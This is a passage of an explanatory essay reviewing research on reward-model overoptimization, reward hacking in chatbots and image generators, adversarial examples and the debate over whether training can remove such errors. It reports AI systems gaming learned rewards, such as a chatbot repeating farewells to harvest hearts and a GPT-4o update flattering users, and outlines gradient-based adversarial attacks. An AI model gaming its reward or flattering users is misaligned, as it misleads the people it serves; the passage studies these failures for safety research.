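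These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

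Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model has errors of its own. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which leaves out the gold model's own departures from human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If a proxy and the gold model overrate the same responses, optimization toward those responses looks like real improvement.

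### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of weights. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β shrank as proxies grew. The drop in β has a large effect because the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If the ratio rises from 3 to 4, the peak is 2.7 times as far out and the KL divergence there is 7.4 times as large.

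More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on a set four times as large improved results, but training four times on the same set did not. Gao and colleagues could not find as neat a formula for the effect of data as for that of proxy size.

A larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner than a smaller one, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The model with 6 billion weights started with better responses than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both models. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

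The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, did no better than stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, both to achieve the same improvement and before quality fell, and some of that movement was unrelated to the score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

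Developers can also collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to the improved responses, much as Hibbard suggested in 2004. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their formula implies. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, each round gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

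so relabeling adds β × d × log k. Under these assumptions, the highest achievable gold score is k times as high as with one round, because every round can climb to a fresh peak. That cannot continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The calculation does show why fresh labels are attractive: they reduce the loss that comes from β, though not whatever noise already limits α.

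### Noise or unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which α falls short of the proxy score's slope to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed noise would not make the gold score fall, so the decline must have another cause. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data. A proxy that learns to reward length would then keep rewarding it at lengths where extra length no longer helps.

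This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it, because heavy-tailed independent errors can also eliminate the gains. Such errors only return quality to its starting level, whereas in the fitted formulas quality falls below that level without limit. Nobody can check that quality falls without limit, but a tuned model that ends up worse than the original is evidence against independent error as the whole explanation.

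### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods, known as DPO, IPO and SLiC. In these methods, the language model contains an implied score for every response:

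implied score = τ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original)

where τ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the original. Training raises the implied scores of the responses people chose relative to those they rejected.

The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of τ. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat one written by a person. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original. When τ allowed a lot of movement, the 6.9-billion-weight models usually performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO was an exception and showed little or no decline.

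The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different models fit the same labels. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the original model gave A and B equal probability, training only requires that the new model do the same. Giving each a probability of one half satisfies this, but so does putting nearly all the probability on C and splitting the rest evenly. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were not in the training data.

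The trained model is, by construction, the one that is optimal for its implied scores, so an error in those scores appears directly in what it writes. This holds even though no program searches for high-scoring responses here and training doesn't use the model's own outputs. The usual accuracy test measures how often the implied scores agree with people's choices. Under DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries.

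### How much optimization a dataset can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, in nats. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

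They derive this from a simplified model in which the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. No method of using the comparisons can then achieve an average gain greater than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit depends on K because moving K nats away from a model that has no information about the values can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, one can pick the highest-valued of those 2pM, and the average maximum of that many normal draws is no higher than the formula allows.

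Aouad and colleagues also describe a dataset that gets close to the limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank them all. Ranking fewer responses reduces the gain, but when both budgets are large, it is still at least about 70 percent of the theoretical maximum.

They advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of draws, n, should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. With ten times as many comparisons, n can be ten times as large, which adds only 2.3 nats to K. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40 percent.

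To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied it to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all numbers of draws. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The formula still explained about 95 percent when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

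These results are much stronger evidence against rapid growth with data than for √log M specifically. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from √log M. With noise-free labels, the tests did favor √log M for both larger proxies. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so increasing M meant adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may have come from a greater variety of prompts.

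The advice about K has less support than the formula for data. Nobody measured p, and the experiment used the gold model, which developers don't have, to find the best number of draws. The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. It assumes an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true value given the labels, and optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the true value on average. The decline must come from the ways trained reward models fall short of that ideal.

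### Chatbots tuned on users' reactions

Commercial training offers larger tests, but companies rarely isolate one cause. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict when a user would put a heart on a chatbot's response, which users do for about one message in 1,000. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly optimized for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

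The researchers then used this reward model to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7 percent and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. Helpfulness scores fell further with the larger weight, and safety scores fell in both versions. Strong optimization could also make the chatbot repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the reward model had evidently learned to score farewells highly.

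The reward model's predictions about hearts were largely right, since real users did leave more of them. The problem was mostly the choice of target, as in Yudkowsky's example of the face wired into a smile. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of concept divergence than the headline figure might suggest, but it is good evidence that a strong correlation across ordinary versions of a chatbot does not make a score safe to maximize.

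OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

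OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for responses containing those words than for other responses to the same problem. Repeated selection amplified this slight, unintended bias until the habit was conspicuous. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data.

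Errors of this kind can also make a model less capable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training against a learned helpfulness reward eventually lowered performance on complex reasoning tasks while the reward went up.

### Image generators tuned against learned scorers

Image generators are closer to the 2008 example, because the learned concept judges pictures and the optimized system makes them. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator against several scorers, one at a time. Training against HPS, a scorer that learned from people's choices between images, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training against an object detector produced simple scenes with easily detectable objects, and the scores for beauty fell. With every scorer, the generator produced distorted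 objects, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image had such a defect and the other did not. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in only 53 percent of pairs, and the best existing scorer did so in 68 percent with ties counted as half. The scorers could therefore barely detect these defects at all, rather than missing only rare cases that a powerful search would find, so training did not discourage them. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly.

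Tuning still did more good than harm on one benchmark. The overall and realism scores of the generator trained against HPS both rose, the overall score from 0.28 to 0.36. The generator was weak before tuning, so it had plenty of room to improve.

*GARDO* (2025) also notes that generators exploit scorers by using extreme saturation or visual noise, and that restraining the generator prevents the worst of this but slows learning. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), the HPS score rose during training while other scores and visible quality got worse.

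Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, starting from stronger generators, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a reward model with 27 billion weights on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people choose between the outputs of competing models. They then used it to tune FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion weights. An AI judge compared pictures from the tuned and untuned generators. Even at its best, the tuned version won only 50.7 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Its pictures remained attractive but left out more and more of what the prompts described.

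Another generator, Ideogram-4, got worse when tuned on the same reward model plus a reward for legible text. It won only 26.6 percent of comparisons with its untuned version. If the judge was right, independent error cannot explain this kind of loss. However, people did not rate either of these versions, and the judge's instructions put faithfulness to the prompt first. Voters on Arena might have been more forgiving of a beautiful picture with a missing object.

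Ban and colleagues got better results by adding rewards for including everything the prompt asked for and, where the prompt was strict, for adding nothing else. FLUX.2-dev then won 64.2 percent of comparisons. It still sometimes put gibberish on objects or turned a storybook illustration into a photograph, so the researchers built detectors for both faults. When they rewarded the generator for satisfying the detectors, it won 52.6 percent. When a detected fault only canceled any positive reward for attractiveness, it won 63.5 percent. They had expected this difference because rewarding the generator for satisfying a detector gives it another target to exploit.

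Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without detectors raised the figure to 66 percent, and human voters did evaluate this version. Its Arena rating was 69 points higher than the untuned generator's, equivalent to winning about 60 percent of votes between the two. More data also helped, roughly as Aouad and colleagues would predict. Before the detectors were in use, a reward model trained on 10,000 votes gave a win rate of 53.7 percent, one trained on 100,000 gave 60.7, and one trained on the full 5.6 million gave 64.2. Each training recipe had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

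### How far the searches went

The controlled experiments with language models used modest amounts of search. If one response in a million is a high-scoring error, a sample of 60,000 will include one only about 6 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed. But the systems in these experiments could only produce text or images, so they could not manufacture the objects a scorer was judging or interfere with the people who supplied the labels. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

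The test prompts also resembled the training prompts. Aouad and colleagues drew both sets from one collection, and Ban and colleagues drew both from the same population of users. Ban and colleagues also tried 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, where their best version of FLUX.2-dev won 60.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 66 percent on their own prompts. They attribute the smaller gain to the benchmark's simpler prompts.

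The reward-model experiments are nearly the reverse of CoinRun, because they keep the prompts much the same while selecting responses more and more strongly. Any large shift in the reward model's inputs therefore comes from the optimization itself. A fall in quality under these conditions is direct evidence about optimization pressure, but it doesn't show how accurate the same reward model would be if users also began asking for things its labelers had never seen.

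## Image classifiers under natural shift and under deliberate search

The CoinRun and reward-model experiments each tested one kind of failure. In image classification, researchers have tested the same networks on new photographs and under deliberate search for inputs they misclassify. If one flaw causes both failures, a network that resists the search should also do better on the new photographs.

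### Following the gradient to an error

An *adversarial example* is a picture that a search has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The search adjusts pixels the way training adjusts weights, by following the *gradient*, the direction in which the error changes fastest. Zack M. Davis points out in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that the same property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack.

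Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a cat as a dog. The attacker's program computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the "dog" score, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. A common version, *projected gradient descent*, also limits how far the picture can get from the original. If a step exceeds the limit, the program moves the picture back within it. Distance is often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

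Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01.

Unlike the smile maximizer, which only searches for a high score, these attacks search for a wrong answer. They also stay close to a real photograph, which makes errors easy to count, since people would still call a barely altered photograph of a cat a cat. But a molecular smiley face isn't close to any photograph of a person, so a network could classify every slightly altered photograph correctly and still give it a high score.

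### Errors that sampling misses

A search can find errors where ordinary testing finds none, even on the same kind of input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this on an artificial task with a known correct answer. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point. Half the points lay on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The network had to classify each point as inner or outer.

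After training on 50 million points, one network correctly classified 10 million random points from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors by following the gradient while moving only along the sphere, so the training distribution could have produced every point they tried. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

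Rare errors are easier to reach in high dimensions. On the inner sphere, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose a network misclassifies every point whose first coordinate is above 0.14. Only about one point in 1,000 is that far out, but most points have a first coordinate near zero and need to move only about 0.14 to become errors. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, errors covering the same share of the surface would fit into a small cap around one pole, about 1.4 away from a point on the equator.

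Gilmer and colleagues show that no other arrangement of the errors would put them farther away on average. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

z / √n

where z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a normally distributed value is as rare as the errors. For an error rate of one in 1,000, z is 3.1 and the distance is 0.14. To double that distance, designers would have to cut the error rate to about one in 3 billion. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) makes a similar argument and extends it to images, with bounds that don't depend on the shape of the boundary between classes.

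Enough data removed the errors completely for a second network, whose design suited the task. After a rotation of the axes, this network classifies a point as inner if

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² < 1

The network classifies every point correctly only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. Suppose half are 0.4 and half are 1.2. The sum is then close to 0.8 for a random inner point and 1.35 for a random outer point, so the network gets both right. But an inner point on an axis where α is 1.2 gives a sum of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, while a search can move straight toward it.

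With 50 million training points, the network learned 500 correct values. With one million, it still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet most of its values were wrong (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption). Further training of a perfect network improved its average loss but introduced errors within 1,000 steps. Training optimizes the average loss, which can be low even if some errors remain.

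Geometry doesn't fully explain the errors of networks that classify real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An actual network had a lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Designers could therefore make such a network much harder to attack without improving its test score.

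Many of the errors that a search finds also lie outside the training distribution. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task with almost unlimited training data. Most ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures difficult. A search found errors almost everywhere, including many obvious ones. Confining the search to pictures the task could produce reduced the number of errors by 90 percent, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary test errors.

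### Patterns that people overlook

A picture altered to fool one network often fools separately trained networks too, which suggests that these errors are not only accidents of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the shared errors to *non-robust features*, which are patterns in the pixels that help to predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes.

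In their definition, a feature f is a function that turns a picture x into a number, and the label y is either 1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is non-robust if this average becomes negative when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture until a network put it in a different class, then relabeled it with that class. A person would see only mislabeled pictures, such as a cat labeled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

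When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly. When they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, it got 43.7 percent right. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. The second result is more striking because a network that learned "deer" from the visible cats would have misclassified the ordinary photographs. The new network must have learned something about real deer from changes that people could barely see.

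*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) gives another possible cause for part of the first result. The alterations may add faint traces of features that people do use, and these could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random labels. This explanation fits the second result less well, because the obvious features there all pointed to the wrong answer.

Some adversarial examples appear to be accidents. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that fool one network while ten others still classify the picture correctly. These alterations fooled the original network 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained network 0.8 percent of the time. For the standard attack, the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 percent. Nakkiran also repeated the mislabeling experiment with the new alterations. The network trained this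 way classified 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for the standard attack.

Nakkiran's simplest example uses pictures that are all black or all white, with a little noise and one label in ten reversed. A simple rule could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But once a network had learned to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the accidental ones would not remove the ones that do. In January 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* still treated the two kinds as separate problems, and used the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots in one particular set of weights.

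Non-robust features, like the weather in the tank story, accompany the label in training, but the designers never had them in mind. A new camera could break the connection by chance, and an attacker can break it on purpose, so one flaw could cause both failures. An adversarial bug, by contrast, depends on one network's weights and not on any pattern in the data, so new photographs would expose it only by coincidence.

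### Noise, new photographs and attacks

The best evidence for a shared flaw comes from random noise. Adding random noise to pictures is a distribution shift rather than a deliberate search, because nobody chooses the noise to exploit the network's errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network's error rate on noisy pictures predicts how small a change to a picture can make the network misclassify it.

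For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, the error rate under noise with standard deviation σ exactly determines the distance to the nearest error, which is z × σ, with z defined as before. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1 percent of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise moves it by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise.

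When Ford and colleagues attacked several neural networks, the nearest errors they could find were mostly at about the distances predicted for weighted sums, even though the networks are not weighted sums. Training on noisy pictures also made networks somewhat harder to attack. *Adversarial training*, in which a program attacks the training pictures and the network learns the correct labels for the altered versions, reduced errors on noisy pictures. Several published defenses that other researchers had already broken did not help with noise, so a noise test is an easy way to expose a false defense.

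The link weakens for other kinds of shift. Adversarial training improved accuracy on blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, an ordinary network was 85.7 percent accurate, while an adversarially trained one was 55.3 percent accurate.

It weakens further with real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 networks trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. One test used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers gathered by reproducing the original collection procedure.

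Every ordinary network was less accurate on the new photographs, and its accuracy on the old ones almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on the new ones. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*, the number of percentage points by which a network's accuracy on the new photographs exceeds this prediction. If a network is predicted to get 70 percent and gets 73, its effective robustness is 3 points. Without this adjustment, any improvement in general accuracy would look like resistance to shift.

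Among networks that weren't trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness against attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so resistance to attacks barely predicted how a network would handle new photographs. For effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24.

Adversarially trained networks did beat the prediction on some other tests:

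| Test | Points above prediction | Points above an ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring frames of video, first dataset | 6.7 (average) | −8.5 (average) |
| Neighboring frames of video, second dataset | 4.9 (average) | −0.7 (average) |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 22.7 (best network) | 5.7 (same network) |

The video tests include a small search. For each network, the researchers took the worst result from a group of neighboring frames, so the choice of frame depended on the network's errors. Training against a search unsurprisingly helped there, although the networks' absolute accuracy was usually lower than without it. The result for paintings and sculptures is a real exception, perhaps because networks that rely less on fine pixel patterns cope better when an artist has removed those patterns.

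Another of the tests, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Selecting photographs for one network's errors had therefore produced a test on which accuracy rose quickly as networks improved.

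Training on much more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of their loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy current networks lose.

Both sets of results make sense if networks have several flaws. Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns leads to errors under noise and attack, while new photographs also bring unfamiliar objects, angles and scenes. The near-zero correlation is strong evidence against inferring one kind of robustness from the other, but it doesn't prove that the failures have nothing in common. Adversarial training might repair a shared flaw and introduce new ones, as the contrast result suggests.

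### Searching a classifier that has learned to resist

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Madry and colleagues instead looked for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has done its worst:

minimize over the weights: average of [ maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ ]

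At each training step, a program runs projected gradient descent to find a harmful change δ to each picture, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered picture correctly. The method assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label y, which is reasonable only if the changes are small.

Madry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in this way and then attacked it with larger and larger changes. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, accuracy fell sharply only once the changes were big enough for people to make sense of them. For example, the attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. But the changes still included some meaningless specks, and the network was still vulnerable to attacks that didn't follow the gradient in the usual way.

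Some of this resistance can come from the training data alone. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant to attack.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran an experiment closer to the smile maximizer. They began with random blurs that matched the average colors and layout of a class, then followed the gradient to raise the score for that class. With an adversarially trained network, the search produced recognizable images of animals and objects instead of the meaningless patterns that ordinary networks tend to score highly.

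These pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one automatic measure and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, was 259.0, against BigGAN's 233.1. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, was 36.0, against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one used to calculate the Inception Score.

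The adversarially trained network was only 45 percent accurate on ImageNet, so a network can misclassify most ordinary photographs and still guide a search toward recognizable pictures. This is further evidence that the two abilities are separate. The search also exposed a mistaken concept in one adversarially trained classifier. When the researchers used it to turn horses into zebras, the search changed the background instead of the animal, which suggests that the classifier relied on the background much as the network in the tank story relied on the weather.

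### Pictures that change people's answers

If a search against a resistant network changes what a picture shows, people should change their answers too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using nine animal categories. The search could change each photograph by a distance of up to 30, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category.

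Image changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed to fool an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on how far the image could change, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

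This is good evidence that adversarial training brings a network's concepts closer to people's. If people now call the altered dog a cat, the network has not clearly made a mistake by labeling it one. But the match is incomplete. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the network, so many pictures fool the network but not people.

The experiment also shows a weakness in using human judgment as the standard. Without any human feedback, a program found small changes that reversed people's answers. If designers use quick human labels to define the intended concept, a search could exploit the labelers' errors as well as the network's. People might give better labels if they had more time or could compare the altered picture with the original.

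### The 2018 disagreement

In 2018, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles", where an input that looks typical of the training data gets an unintended answer. He thought developers could not remove them with any realistic amount of computing power. He also predicted that, by the time developers tried to build human-level AI from such networks, every competitive training method would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

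Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly would take a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite. He also argued that developers could train a system on the strange inputs its own optimization produced, and keep training it as those inputs changed.

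The remaining case is a single error that does irreparable harm before anyone can correct it. Christiano hoped to handle this case with a system that keeps a wide margin around catastrophic actions. Such a system would not have to match the intended concept everywhere, so many squiggles would be harmless. He did not claim to have shown that developers could train it.

The spheres study supports each side in part. Its authors include Ian Goodfellow, whom Yudkowsky had named as the person to fund on this problem. With 50 times as much data, one network went from hundreds of wrong values to none, as Christiano would expect. But that network's design already suited spheres, and a more general network trained on the same 50 million points still had errors that a search could find. Davis considers the Gaziv experiment a sign that ironing out the squiggles "may prove to be feasible after all". The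 experiment supports Christiano's side for small changes to photographs, but it doesn't show that more data would remove the remaining errors.

One reply to Davis's essay argues that adversarial training treats symptoms by teaching a network to rely less on certain features. Another points out that larger networks already rely more on shape and less on texture. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96 percent of the time, and a vision model with 22 billion weights does so 87 percent of the time. The first commenter asks whether size alone made networks rely more on shape or whether designers had also been working to correct the bias toward texture.

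The same commenter raises a more serious problem with using adversarial training to protect an AI's values, which is that it requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each result. Researchers can assume that a barely altered cat is still a cat, but a superintelligence that rearranges the world would create situations far from any example people have labeled. Developers would have to ask people to judge these situations, which would be slow and expensive, and people's judgments may have adversarial examples too.

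## Whether well-learned concepts answer the 2008 argument

Since deep learning began to produce convincing pictures and fluent text, several writers have argued that its success refutes the 2008 worry about smiling faces. They say Yudkowsky expected a system trained on examples to miss something essential about a human concept, but modern systems learn complicated concepts and miss very little. They conclude that a system trained on examples of what people value should come close enough to be safe.

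### Faces with noses

The best-known version is Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence. The essay responds to a 2009 post in which Yudkowsky called human value "fragile", arguing that leaving a single component out of an AI's goal could make the future worthless. In his example, an AI whose goal left out boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

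Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face. Yet image generators don't leave out noses. The essay shows eight faces, not picked for quality, from a website that generates them. Almost none of the site's faces had an obvious defect, though one was made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from a large amount of data tends to get many things slightly wrong instead of leaving one out completely.

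*Ironing Out the Squiggles* accepts this point and adds an example from language. English speakers put adjectives of opinion before those of size, and size before age, as in "a lovely little old house". Language models follow this rule without anyone having programmed it in, though someone could once have argued that English was too fragile for a machine to learn.

These successes weaken one part of the 2008 case. The argument from the number of possible concepts applies to faces and adjectives as much as to smiles. Since modern networks learned those too, their inductive biases must suit many human concepts quite well. But the generated faces resemble the photographs the generator learned from, so they are weak evidence about distribution shift. They show that a learner with enough varied data rarely leaves out an essential feature, but not what it will do when two features that always occurred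 together no longer do, as happened with the agent that ran past the coin.

### Sampling and maximizing

A face generator turns a random list of numbers into a picture and is trained to make pictures much like its training examples, so a user who asks for a face gets a typical one. The smile maximizer instead produces whatever scores highest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made this reply to the faces argument, asking whether the image a system rates as most face-like would look human.

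Readers of the essay disagreed about what "most face-like" means. One took it to mean the face that a generator makes from its most likely input, a list of zeros. That face looks ordinary, but it is only the most typical face. A classifier can also rate pictures, and the picture it rates highest may not be typical at all. Another reader compared this to writing a very good essay. Knowing what the most typical essay looks like helps the writer little, and the writer needs a judge of quality that remains reliable for unusual essays.

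Image generators tuned against learned scorers produced distorted bodies, which supports Soares's distinction. But a search for images that an adversarially trained classifier would score highly produced recognizable animals, so the highest-scoring image need not be grotesque. Its appearance depends on the scorer, and a generator's ordinary output doesn't show how good a scorer is.

Faces are also an unusually easy case because people recognize them almost perfectly, so the training data contain few mistakes. People are much worse at judging which large plans will turn out well, so a system that learned their judgments exactly would also learn their mistakes.

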